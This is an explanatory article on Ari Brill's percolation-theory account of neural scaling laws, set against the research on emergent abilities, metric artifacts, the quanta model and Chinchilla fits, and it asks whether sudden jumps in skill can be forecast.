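# Ari Brill on emergent capabilities and forecasting AI from the structure of data

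## Before 2024: smooth error curves and sudden skills

Ari Brill, a former astrophysicist, builds mathematical models of how AI systems form internal representations of the world. He works at Principles of Intelligence, an organisation formerly called PIBBSS. In *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), he looked to the structure of the training data to explain why the error of neural networks falls along such regular curves as the networks grow. Researchers had known about these curves for several years, but the curves seemed at odds with the observation that some skills seemed to appear suddenly.

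### Loss and power laws

Developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training reduces an error called the loss, which is usually the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.90 has a loss of about 0.105 on that token. At 0.99, the loss is about 0.010.

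In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the average loss falls as a power of model size, of dataset size and of the computation used for training, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. This kind of relationship is called a neural scaling law. Under a power law, multiplying the size by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by another fixed factor. The exponent they measured for model size was about 0.076, so having ten times as many parameters (a network's adjustable numbers) multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or roughly 0.84.

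If a model with 1 million parameters had a loss of 4.00 (an invented starting point), the law would give a loss of 3.36 at 10 million parameters, 2.82 at 100 million and 2.37 at 1 billion. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters. The improvement is slow but predictable, so anyone who has measured the first three models can estimate the loss of the fourth before training it.

### Skills that appeared at a particular size

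The loss averages over everything in the data, but people use language models for particular tasks, and performance on some of these seemed to improve suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted it. They collected dozens of examples.

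Arithmetic is the best-known example. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. As these figures suggest, the threshold for a skill can vary between models. Wei and colleagues pointed out that better training data, for instance, could lower it.

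One of their cases shows how such a jump can mislead a forecaster. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's one-shot scores did not rise above chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, so its developers suspected a limit in the architecture or the training objective. They proposed training a bidirectional model of similar size. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign, which showed that more scale was enough.

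Wei and colleagues also measured the cross-entropy on the correct answers for six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests. The cross-entropy was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. The researchers did not think this settled the matter, because it did not explain why the scores rose sharply or help predict at what scale they would.

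### Is the jump in the model or in the marking?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed a general explanation from that kind of observation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer is marked correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent, it answers correctly with probability p¹⁰. They acknowledged that errors are not independent in real models, but the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The table applies this formula to a ten-step task, using illustrative figures that are not from the paper.

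| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the third-last and last rows, a seemingly small rise in accuracy per step, from 0.90 to 0.99, lifts the all-or-nothing score from about 35% to 90%. At the top of the table, a large gain in accuracy per step, from 0.50 to 0.70, hardly changes the score. A test with only a hundred questions would probably record the 0.1% score as zero, and the model would appear to lack the skill altogether.

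Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump suddenly for a different reason. The usual score is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise, so with two options, raising the correct option's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. This matters because Wei and colleagues had cited classification tasks as a reason to doubt that missing partial credit could fully explain sudden gains in skill.

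Schaeffer and colleagues found evidence for the measurement explanation by rescoring GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wholly correct answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but generated many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. Across BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The researchers also made simple image-compression networks appear to gain an ability suddenly, by counting an image as reconstructed only when its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

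They said in the paper that they were not claiming real jumps never happen. Their explanation also does not let forecasters date a jump from the average loss curve alone. Raising accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss on those steps about tenfold. If that loss fell only as fast as the average loss on text, with an exponent of 0.076, the improvement would take over ten trillion times as many parameters. So a model family that makes such a jump within a factor of ten or a hundred in size must be improving on that task far faster than on average.

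Later work found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on MMLU and C-Eval using accuracy, the probability given to the correct choice, and the Brier score (a squared-error measure). All three began to improve once pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and inside networks during single training runs. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a change of mechanism.

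Another explanation for sudden skills is that the multiplication occurs in the task rather than in the scoring. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa and colleagues trained image generators on simple synthetic concepts. They found that performance on combinations depended on the product of performance on the individual concepts, so the ability to produce new combinations appeared suddenly. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), Arora and Goyal treated complex language skills as combinations of basic ones and derived from the scaling laws that competence at the combinations emerges at a very similar rate to competence at the basic skills.

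### Scaling as ever finer approximation

None of this explained why the average loss follows a power law. Two theories did, but they gave very different accounts of what a network does as it grows.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, started from the idea that data vary in far fewer ways than their format allows. A photograph may contain a million pixel values, but photographs of one head turning differ mainly in a single number, the angle. Such photographs lie on a low-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel values. The number of independent directions along the manifold is its intrinsic dimension, D.

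On this account, a network approximates a smooth function on the surface by dividing the surface into small cells. Covering the surface with cells of side s takes about s^(−D) cells, so a model with capacity N can use cells of side about N^(−1/D). If the model assigns one constant value to each cell, its error within a cell is proportional to s and its squared error to s², so the loss is proportional to N^(−2/D). If it fits a sloping plane in each cell instead, the error is proportional to s², the squared error to s⁴, and the loss to N^(−4/D). Networks built from the common ReLU unit produce functions made of flat pieces joined together, so the exponent −4/D applies to them.

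Brill later wrote the exponent as c/D, where c depends on the type of model and D is the dimension. The higher the dimension, the more slowly the loss falls as capacity grows. With c = 4 and D = 4, doubling the capacity halves the loss, but with D = 40, doubling it reduces the loss by only about 7%.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training small "student" networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, whose number of inputs they could set. The dimension they measured inside the students closely matched the one implied by the scaling exponent. The match was worse for language models, where an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but measurements in GPT-type models gave 90 or more. This gap is consistent with the theory, because the theory only sets a minimum for the exponent and functions with special structure can be learned faster. But it makes the theory of little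 use for predicting the actual exponent for language.

This picture also offers no obvious way for a skill to appear suddenly. As the cells shrink, the approximation improves gradually everywhere, so any sudden jump in a test score would have to come from how the test converts error into marks.

### Scaling as a growing stock of skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed that what networks learn comes in discrete pieces, which they called quanta. A quantum might be the ability to continue a numbered list, or to predict where a line breaks in text of fixed width. They found both abilities by grouping tokens on which a language model's gradients (the directions in which training would adjust its parameters) were similar.

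The theory assumes that some quanta are useful far more often than others and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. It also assumes that the kth most frequently used quantum is needed in a share of cases proportional to k^(−(alpha+1)), where alpha is a positive constant. If learning each quantum removes the same amount of error from every case that needs it, the removable loss left after the first n quanta is proportional to the sum of the later shares, which shrinks approximately as n^(−alpha). With alpha set to 1, a network with 10 quanta has about 5.8% of the removable loss left, and one with 100 has about 0.6%. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the removable loss also follows a power law in model size, with exponent alpha. If learning a quantum requires some minimum number of examples, the removable loss follows a power law in the amount of training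 data, with exponent alpha/(alpha+1).

Sudden jumps in skill are compatible with a smooth error curve here because each quantum is either learned or not, but accounts for so little of the total loss that learning it barely changes the curve. As a hypothetical example, if a skill is needed on one token in 100,000 and learning it cuts the loss on that token from 5 bits to zero, the average loss falls by only 0.00005 bits, though someone who wanted that skill would see a large improvement.

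To show that the mechanism could work, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Each input had a label identifying the puzzle and a string of 100 zeros and ones. The network had to determine whether the number of ones in three positions specific to that puzzle was odd or even. As the researchers enlarged the networks or the training set, the networks learned individual puzzles abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the mean loss declined as a smooth power law. Because the researchers had built both the separate skills and the power law into the data, the result shows only that data of this kind would yield scaling laws, not that language is data of this kind.

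For this they used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, and recorded the loss of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on each of about 10 million tokens. They borrowed terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. A monogenic prediction should improve in one step, at the model size where its quantum is learned, while a polygenic one should improve in many small steps at different sizes, which together look like a slope.

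Most of the token curves improved at several model sizes, and some dropped abruptly at one. This is consistent with language consisting mostly of polygenic tasks and a minority of monogenic ones, but other explanations are possible, and the labels presuppose that quanta exist. Michaud and colleagues added that the abrupt drops might be noise, and that training several models of each size from different random starting points would be a better test. Schaeffer and colleagues, though sceptical of published jumps, thought it an open and interesting possibility that quanta were the source of some emergent abilities.

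By 2024, one theory had a single smooth surface and no natural jumps, while another had many skills, each learned suddenly. The second theory depended on an assumption about how often skills are needed. Brill objected that this line of work showed how a power law in the data could produce a power law in the loss, but not why data from fields as different as text and images should have that structure.

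## December 2024: deriving the error curve from the structure of data

To explain why data should have this structure, Brill treated a dataset as a random pattern on a lattice and applied percolation theory, the physics of the clusters that form in such patterns. In his model, the sizes and shapes of the clusters determine how quickly the loss can fall.

### Two assumptions about data

Brill assumes that different inputs require different behaviour. Depending on the prompt, a language model may have to write a sonnet, a Python program or a chess move. He represents this with a higher-order function, one that returns another function. Given an input x, it returns the function f_x that suits the context, and f_x returns the right answer. Within a context the answers vary smoothly, as they do in Sharma and Kaplan's theory.

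He also assumes that the format of the input is unrelated to the structure of the world it describes. People can speak, write or sign the same sentence, and a computer can store it as a list of tokens, without changing its meaning. A general-purpose learner has no built-in information about how its input format corresponds to the world, so Brill treats the correspondence as random.

This assumption does not hold for all data. When experts choose the columns of a table, they build some of the relevant structure into the format. Mathematical puzzles whose symbols mirror the operations also have structure built in this way, and Brill cites Michaud and colleagues' work as an example. The assumption also fails for a model that relies only on surface statistics. Language probably mixes both kinds of structure, and he expects the theory to apply only in proportion to the part that comes from the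 world.

### From inputs to clusters

Brill represents every possible input as a point on a lattice with d dimensions, one for each independent way in which inputs can vary. Two neighbouring points are joined if the function for either one gives the right answer at both. A connected group of points, called a cluster, serves as a quantum. If a point has no connections, a model can only memorise it, because nothing the model learns elsewhere applies there.

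Because the input format is random, the pattern of connections is random too. The model therefore has one main setting, the probability p that a connection exists. Filling points at random instead of connecting them gives the same results. The model's behavior depends on whether p is below or above the critical threshold, p_c.

The threshold is easy to work out in many dimensions. Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson (2026) explain in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* that a random path through a high-dimensional space almost never crosses itself, so clusters branch like trees without forming loops. Each point has 2d neighbours, so a path that reaches a point from one of them finds, on average, p(2d − 1) connections leading onwards. The cluster can grow without limit only if this number is above 1, which puts the threshold at 1/(2d − 1), or about 0.5% for d =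 100.

Below the threshold, all clusters are finite and very large ones are exponentially rare. At the threshold, the number of clusters with s points falls as a power law, s^(−tau). Above it, one giant cluster dominates the lattice. For any lattice dimension d of six or more, tau is 5/2 and the clusters have an intrinsic dimension D of 4. A cluster twice as wide as another therefore has about 16 times as many points.

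Brill's model covers both older theories. Above the threshold, the data form one dominant structure, as in Sharma and Kaplan's theory, while at or below it they form many separate pieces, as in the theory of Michaud and colleagues.

### Why alpha equals 1

Michaud and colleagues had left alpha as a number to measure. Brill derives it from tau in four steps:

1. At the threshold, the number of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2). Each holds s points, so the chance that a random point lies in a cluster of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2).
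2. Adding up the chances for all larger clusters, the probability that a point lies in a cluster of size s or more is proportional to s^(−1/2).
3. He takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this probability. If k is proportional to s^(−1/2), then s is proportional to k^(−2), so the tenth-largest cluster is a hundredth of the size of the largest.
4. A cluster contributes to the loss in proportion to its size. Setting k^(−2) equal to k^(−(alpha+1)) gives alpha = 1.

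The last step is simple if every point is a separate question with one answer. It is harder to derive for a language model, which sees part of an input and has to predict the rest. If a cluster has width R, the number of relevant predictions is proportional to R^(D−1), and the gain on each is roughly proportional to R as long as the cluster is neither very small nor very large. The total gain is then roughly proportional to R^D, which is again proportional to the cluster's size.

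The third step is more doubtful. The probability in step 2 is a share of points, so a cluster with a million points counts a million times. If each cluster counts once, the same formulas imply that the number of clusters with at least s points falls as s^(−3/2), so sizes fall with rank only as k^(−2/3). Alpha would then be negative, but the theory requires it to be positive. The k^(−2) rule does hold if the clusters are collected by picking points at random and taking the whole cluster around each one. The value alpha = 1 and the predictions below therefore depend on real data resembling such a collection.

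### How an ideal model shares its capacity

Suppose a model has N effective degrees of freedom, or units of usable capacity, and allocates n_k of them to the cluster of rank k. Brill sets the remaining loss from that cluster at k^(−(alpha+1)) × n_k^(−c/D). The first factor is the cluster's size, and the second is the approximation error from Sharma and Kaplan's theory. A cluster that gets no capacity contributes its full size to the loss.

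An ideal model puts each new unit where it reduces the loss most. It starts with the largest cluster. As the gains there diminish, adding units to the next-largest cluster becomes equally useful, and then to the one after it. At the optimum, one more unit would reduce the loss equally in every cluster the model has started to learn. This condition makes n_k proportional to k^(−(alpha+1)/(c/D+1)) up to some rank, and clusters beyond that rank get no units.

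For a ReLU network, c is 4. If D is also 4, the exponent c/D is 1, and a cluster's capacity is inversely proportional to its rank. If the model has reached 100 clusters, the largest has 100 units of capacity, the tenth has 10 and the hundredth has 1. The table applies Brill's formulas to this case, but the figures are not his. The loss is scaled so that a model with no capacity has a loss of 1.

| Clusters reached | Capacity needed (N) | Total loss |
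|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 460 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 0.0079 |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 0.0010 |

As with the quanta of Michaud and colleagues, each new cluster is too small to cause a noticeable drop in the error curve. The hundredth cluster is only 1/10,000 the size of the largest. The model also keeps improving on all the clusters it has already started to learn, which helps the total error fall smoothly.

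As N grows, the loss eventually falls at a rate set by the smaller of two exponents, alpha and c/D. If clusters are easy to approximate (c/D much larger than alpha), the model needs little capacity to learn each one almost completely, so N units cover about N clusters and the loss falls as N^(−alpha), as in Michaud and colleagues' theory. If clusters are hard to approximate (c/D much smaller than alpha), most of the loss comes from large clusters that the model has only partly learned, and it falls as N^(−c/D). The table shows the boundary case, where alpha and c/D both equal 1 and the curve approaches its final slope slowly. The exponent is about 0.6 between the first two rows and 0.8 between the last two.

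Training data work differently, because a model cannot choose how many examples it gets from each cluster. With alpha = 1, a random sample of M examples contains about M/k² from the cluster of rank k. This number falls to one at a rank of about √M, so 10,000 examples reach roughly 100 clusters and a million reach roughly 1,000. The clusters the sample misses leave a loss proportional to M^(−1/2). In general, the exponent for data is alpha/(1+alpha) or c/D, whichever is smaller.

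### Why data might lie near the threshold

Brill argues that p is near the threshold because people choose datasets that a machine can usefully learn from, not because anything in the model pushes it there. Learning is both useful and efficient only near the threshold. Far below it, data look random, and a machine can do little except memorise them. Far above it, every answer depends on a large number of inputs, and the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

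Brill thinks it is plausible that language data falls below the threshold, because language models handle so many unrelated tasks. He also cites a 2016 study by Youn and colleagues, who found almost disconnected clusters of related concepts across many human languages. That finding is suggestive, but it does not measure p. Below the threshold, the size at which large clusters become rare grows as the inverse square of the distance between p and p_c, so halving the distance extends the power law to clusters four times as large. In their 2026 paper, Brill and Ingebretsen Carlson list as an assumption that the data is exactly at the threshold.

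### A test on simulated data

Brill tested the predicted curves on artificial datasets of 316 clusters each. He grew each cluster from a single starting site, at the threshold for d = 100, and kept those with 300 to 30 million sites. He chose 316 because, under the s^(−1/2) rule, about one in 316 clusters that reach 300 sites will exceed 30 million. Each site's target value was its parent's value plus a random step, so nearby sites had similar values.

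The learner was a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a site's value from the closest training site. Brill adjusted it to predict more cautiously when that training site was far away. For this method, c is 2, so c/D is 0.5.

Brill first checked the capacity-sharing rule by trying 2,000 random combinations of how steeply capacity fell with rank and where it stopped, with N = 500. The best combinations lay close to the predicted optimum. He then measured the total loss for 50 random seeds, and it matched the predictions for both model size and data size.

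The test supports the step from clusters to total loss, but under favorable conditions. Brill gave the learner each point's cluster label and the cluster's full graph. A neural network would have to work these out from raw inputs, which the theory assumes takes almost no capacity. Brill also fitted a separate factor for each cluster to convert training points into units of capacity, and these factors ranged from 1 to about 20.

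The choice of learner also limited the test. With c/D at 0.5, the approximation error sets the predicted exponent for model size, so the experiment could not show whether the loss falls as N^(−1) when approximation is easy. The two candidate exponents for data are both 0.5, so the experiment could not distinguish them. The simulation also does not resolve the doubt about ranking, because growing a cluster from a random site automatically produces the k^(−2) rule. Brill named neural networks with c above 2 as a next step.

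### How much faster could language models improve?

Brill says that knowing how close language models are to the best possible scaling is essential for forecasting. If they have reached that limit, a forecaster can extend the present curve but should not expect it to steepen. If they have not, a better training method could make each increase in scale reduce error more.

He compared his exponents with those from the best-known measurement, the Chinchilla study of 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss as the sum of a constant that no model can remove, a term that shrinks as parameters increase and a term that shrinks as data increases. They estimated exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the results and obtained 0.35 and 0.37.

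Brill predicts an exponent of 0.5 for data, so he concludes that somewhat more efficient scaling is possible. To halve the data-limited part of the loss, a developer would need 6.5 times as much data at an exponent of 0.37, but 4 times as much at 0.5.

The effect on the total loss would be smaller. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) refits the Chinchilla results. With its constants, the data-limited part of the loss is about 0.11 at 500 billion tokens, on top of an irreducible loss of 1.8. Going to 5 trillion tokens would reduce that part to about 0.047 with the paper's exponent of 0.37, or to 0.034 if the exponent were 0.5 beyond 500 billion tokens, a difference of about 0.01. This comparison is an illustration and not a calculation from either paper.

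More recent fits do not settle how large the gap is. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the data exponent varied from about 0.3 to 0.6 when they fitted each Chinchilla model size separately. The exponent averaged 0.51 in their own small two-layer language models. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) applied the Chinchilla formula to two newer sets of training runs, one from Meta and one called Farseer, and found lower values.

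| Training runs and year of fit | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, 2024 reanalysis | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Chinchilla, 2026 refit | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Meta, 2026 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Farseer, 2026 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Brill's prediction | 1 or 0.39 | 0.5 |

Videau and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula makes systematic errors when a model is very large or very small relative to its data. The formula treats the effects of model size and data as independent, but extra data help more when the model is also larger. They made the predictions more accurate by raising the sum of the model-size and data terms to a power. In their version, the data exponent for a very large model is only about 0.2 on Meta's runs (0.63 × 0.31), so the exponent to compare with 0.5 depends on the formula as well as the data.

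Researchers also disagree about whether a gap means there is room for improvement. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the exponent for data is close to 1/3 because of softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. On their view, better data would lower the curve without making it steeper. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) trace the exponent to how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance and how much a longer context helps prediction, both of which can be measured from text. Their formula closely matched small models trained on children's stories and Wikipedia articles. Barkeshli and colleagues obtained power-law loss curves from random walks on graphs that contained no power laws. A power law in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the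 data consist of percolation clusters.

### Converting capacity into parameters

The forecast for model size is less definite because the theory is about usable capacity, while developers count parameters, and the two need not grow together. For example, one very narrow layer limits what a network can do, however many parameters the other layers have. Some training techniques also reduce usable capacity without removing any parameters.

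Brill considers two ways capacity could grow with the number of parameters. In the mathematical limit of an infinitely wide network, capacity equals the number of parameters, so the predicted exponent is 1 and ten times as many parameters would divide the parameter-limited loss by ten. But he suspects that capacity is smaller in networks that learn their own internal representations, because the features they learn are not independent. The alternative is that capacity grows in proportion to the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. In the Chinchilla models, width grew as the 0.387th power of the number of parameters, so the predicted exponent would be 0.387 and ten times as many parameters would divide this loss by only 2.4.

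The measured exponent is about 0.35, so language models are either far from the limit or almost at it. Brill concludes that more work is needed to tell which.

Some later evidence fits the width version. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power law in width, with an exponent of 0.91 across four families of open models, and inferred an exponent of 0.88 for Chinchilla. Both are close to the value of 1 that Brill's theory gives if capacity follows width. But they attribute the result to superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions. The features overlap, and the interference between them shrinks as width grows. This would happen with many different distributions of features. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the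 matching exponent does not identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

The fitted exponent also depends on how researchers count parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that discrepancies of up to 15% in the published counts hardly affected the fit. However, shifting every model's count up or down by the same amount, up to about 40 million parameters, produced exponents from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or leaving out the parameters that turn tokens into vectors can have a similar effect. An exponent near 0.39 is therefore not enough to show that capacity follows width.

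### Better sampling

The predicted limit for data applies only if the training examples are a random sample. Most examples in such a sample come from the largest clusters, which the model has already learned well. Brill suggests that developers might reduce error faster than the power law predicts by removing some examples from large clusters, adding examples from small ones, or letting the model request the data it needs.

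A million random examples cover about 1,000 clusters, and the clusters they miss account for roughly a thousandth of the loss. If a developer could pick one example from each cluster, and one were enough to learn it, a million examples would cover a million clusters and leave only about a millionth of the loss. In practice, one example would rarely be enough, and the developer would first have to find the clusters. Brill left finding them in natural data to future work.

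## Whether jumps in skill can be seen coming

Brill turned from total loss to individual skills in Appendix K, a section of about a page in the 2024 paper. He wrote that a system's capabilities on particular tasks determine how useful and safe it is, and that the link between loss and capabilities can be complex. He thought it was unclear how best to reconcile skills that appear suddenly with smooth scaling laws.

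### Four complications

For data below the critical threshold, Brill broadly accepts Michaud and colleagues' account, in which a skill that depends on one quantum appears once the model is large enough to learn that quantum. He adds four complications.

Some inputs fit several subtasks at once because they are noisy, incomplete or ambiguous. For example, after the words "She walked to the bank", the story could be about money or a river. The best prediction is a mixture of the predictions for each subtask, so the model's prediction improves whenever it gets better at any of them. This is how polygenic predictions arise in Brill's theory.

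Networks also learn many subtasks in parallel, so even a monogenic task, which depends on a single cluster, can improve smoothly.

Performance can still change abruptly at the smallest model size that learns a relevant cluster. But beyond that size, larger models approximate the function on that cluster more finely, so there may be no noticeable break.

Finally, a model may rely on memorised surface patterns, which the theory does not cover. Brill says these have no defined scaling behaviour and might produce jumps in skill.

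### A corner instead of a cliff

The appendix has no numerical example, so the figures here are not Brill's, but they follow from his capacity-sharing rule. Suppose that alpha and c/D both equal 1 and that a task depends only on the cluster of rank 100. An ideal model gives this cluster its first unit of capacity when N reaches about 460 (100 × ln 100). When N is about 1,060, the model has reached 200 clusters, and the hundredth has 2 units and half its original error. When N is about 6,900, the model has reached 1,000 clusters, and the hundredth has 10 units and a tenth of its original error.

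The table gives the error on three clusters as a share of the error from guessing.

| Capacity (N) | Rank 10 | Rank 100 | Rank 1,000 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 460 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 1,060 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 6,900 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 92,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The curve for rank 100 is flat up to 460, where it has a corner and starts to fall gradually, because in Brill's formula the first unit of capacity leaves the error unchanged and each further unit reduces it a little. In the simplest version of the quanta account, a model has either learned a quantum or not, so the error would drop to zero at once. The last column shows a test with equal numbers of questions from the three clusters. Its average error falls over a 4,000-fold range of capacity, and no single model size stands out.

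How sharp the corner looks depends on c/D. The next table shows the rank-100 cluster at three values of c/D, with alpha still at 1 and capacity treated as finely divisible.

| c/D | N when learning starts | N when error has halved | N when error is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,090 | 4,700 | 130,000 |
| 1 | 460 | 1,060 | 6,900 |
| 4 | 160 | 240 | 680 |

When c/D is 4, the error falls to a tenth within about a fourfold increase in capacity. A researcher comparing models that differ tenfold in capacity would probably call that a jump. When c/D is 0.5, the same improvement takes more than a hundredfold increase. Brill notes that models can learn unusually simple functions faster than the standard exponent implies, so the simplest skills may seem to appear most suddenly.

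Scoring can also turn a corner in the error curve into a jump in the score. Suppose c/D is 1 and a test counts an answer as correct only if the error is below a tenth of the guessing level. The score then stays at zero until N is about 6,900, fifteen times the capacity at which the model began to improve. Someone measuring the error on that task directly would see the improvement well before the score jumped, but someone watching the total loss would not, because a cluster of that rank is too small to show up in it.

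Adding data has a similar effect. The rank-100 cluster first appears when a random sample reaches about 10,000 examples. If c/D is 1, the error on that cluster would halve by about 20,000 examples and fall to a tenth by about 100,000.

These are averages, and chance matters a lot for a single cluster. A sample of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing nothing from the rank-100 cluster. The first example from that cluster has a 90% chance of appearing between roughly 500 and 30,000 examples into the data. Brill uses the average count to derive the total loss. This is reasonable for a sum over many clusters, but it leaves out uncertainty that matters for forecasting one skill.

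Brill's simulations support the corner shape. When he trained and tested his nearest-neighbour learner on one cluster at a time, the error stayed at the guessing level for the first few training points, then fell as a power law with the predicted exponent of 0.5. The factor he fitted for each cluster marks where its plateau ended, typically at about 5 training points. With an exponent of 0.5, a cluster whose plateau ends at 5 points needs 20 points to halve its error and 500 to cut it to a tenth.

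A neural network might leave the plateau differently, since Brill had adjusted this learner to predict cautiously. Forecasters also have reason for caution, because the length of the plateau varied about twentyfold between clusters even though Brill grew them all by the same random process.

### What a forecaster would need to know

A forecaster using this theory to predict when a jump will happen would need to know which clusters the task uses, their ranks, the value of c/D, and how parameters convert into usable capacity. A mistake about any of these can make the forecast badly wrong. For example, someone who mistook a cluster of rank 1,000 for one of rank 100 would expect learning to start at a fifteenth of the capacity it needs.

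The conversion from capacity to parameters can matter even more. Going from an N of 460 to 6,900 takes 15 times as many parameters if capacity equals the number of parameters, but about 1,100 times as many if capacity follows width and width grows as it did in the Chinchilla models.

Brill offers no procedure for finding these quantities for a real task, and they can't be worked out from the total loss alone. Its slope depends on several of them at once, and it does not show which clusters a task uses or where they rank. Brill also assumes that the functions on all clusters are equally complex. If one skill were harder than the rest, a forecast of when it would appear could be far off even if the forecast of total loss were accurate.

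*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) reports the same gap between loss and skills in real language models. Pythia models of the same size that started from different random weights had similar training losses, but their skills varied greatly. This is compatible with the earlier finding that scores on whole exams such as MMLU start to rise at a particular loss, because an exam averages over many skills.

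### Algorithms with a large fixed cost

In a comment on *Dmitry's Koan*, a post by Dmitry Vaintrob on the forum LessWrong, Brill described one way a real jump in skill could occur. Vaintrob argued that researchers can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. For instance, simple statistics on runs of three or four tokens account for most of a large language model's reduction in loss, but they don't explain the model.

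Vaintrob proposed studying a trained network by making deliberately worse versions of it. Researchers would randomly sample weights that are close to the trained ones but give a chosen, higher loss. This should remove memorised details first and keep the mechanisms that reduce loss most relative to their complexity.

Brill asked whether this assumed that mechanisms improve steadily with scale and never go through "a radical qualitative shift". He was concerned about an algorithm that is simple to describe but has a large fixed overhead, so it appears and takes over only once a model reaches some critical size. He suggested that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, might be a real instance. Vaintrob agreed that other measures of complexity were worth studying, but his reply did not address the algorithm with a fixed overhead.

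Brill's formulas can show how such an algorithm would behave, though he did not do this calculation. Suppose that alpha and c/D equal 1, and that an algorithm needs 1,000 units of capacity to work at all but then removes 0.001 from the total loss, on a scale where a model with no capacity has a loss of 1. When N is below about 6,900, the model reduces its loss more by spreading those 1,000 units over ordinary clusters. Above that point the algorithm reduces the loss more, so an ideal model adopts it whole, and the skill goes from absent to complete in one step. At the switch, both uses of the capacity give the same total loss of about 0.0079, so the loss curve does not drop suddenly there even though the skill jumps.

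The data-structure view could include this case if clusters differed in how much capacity a model needs to start learning them, but Brill's formula sets that amount at one unit for every cluster. In-context learning is harder to fit in, because it helps with many clusters at once. The 2024 paper mentions it only briefly. Examples from the same context tend to occur together, so a model may have to divide its capacity between modelling the data and learning from context. Brill also cites Chan and colleagues, who found that clustered data with many rare classes can lead transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to learn in context. The structure of data may therefore help explain why this skill appears, but the theory does not give the model size at which it would.

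### Percolation during learning

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) also uses percolation theory, but applies it to what a model learns during training. Brill treats the probability p as a fixed property of the data, whereas in this paper it rises as the model sees more examples.

The researchers trained a small GPT-type model on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man", and 18,000 properties, such as "tall", divided into ten classes. Sentences could describe an entity only with properties from its own class, and the training data included only some of the valid pairs. The researchers treated an entity and a property as linked if a training sentence combined them. At first the links form many small groups. Once the number of links passes roughly the square root of the product of the entity and property counts, a large connected group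 appears. The researchers proposed that the model can then infer valid pairs it has never seen.

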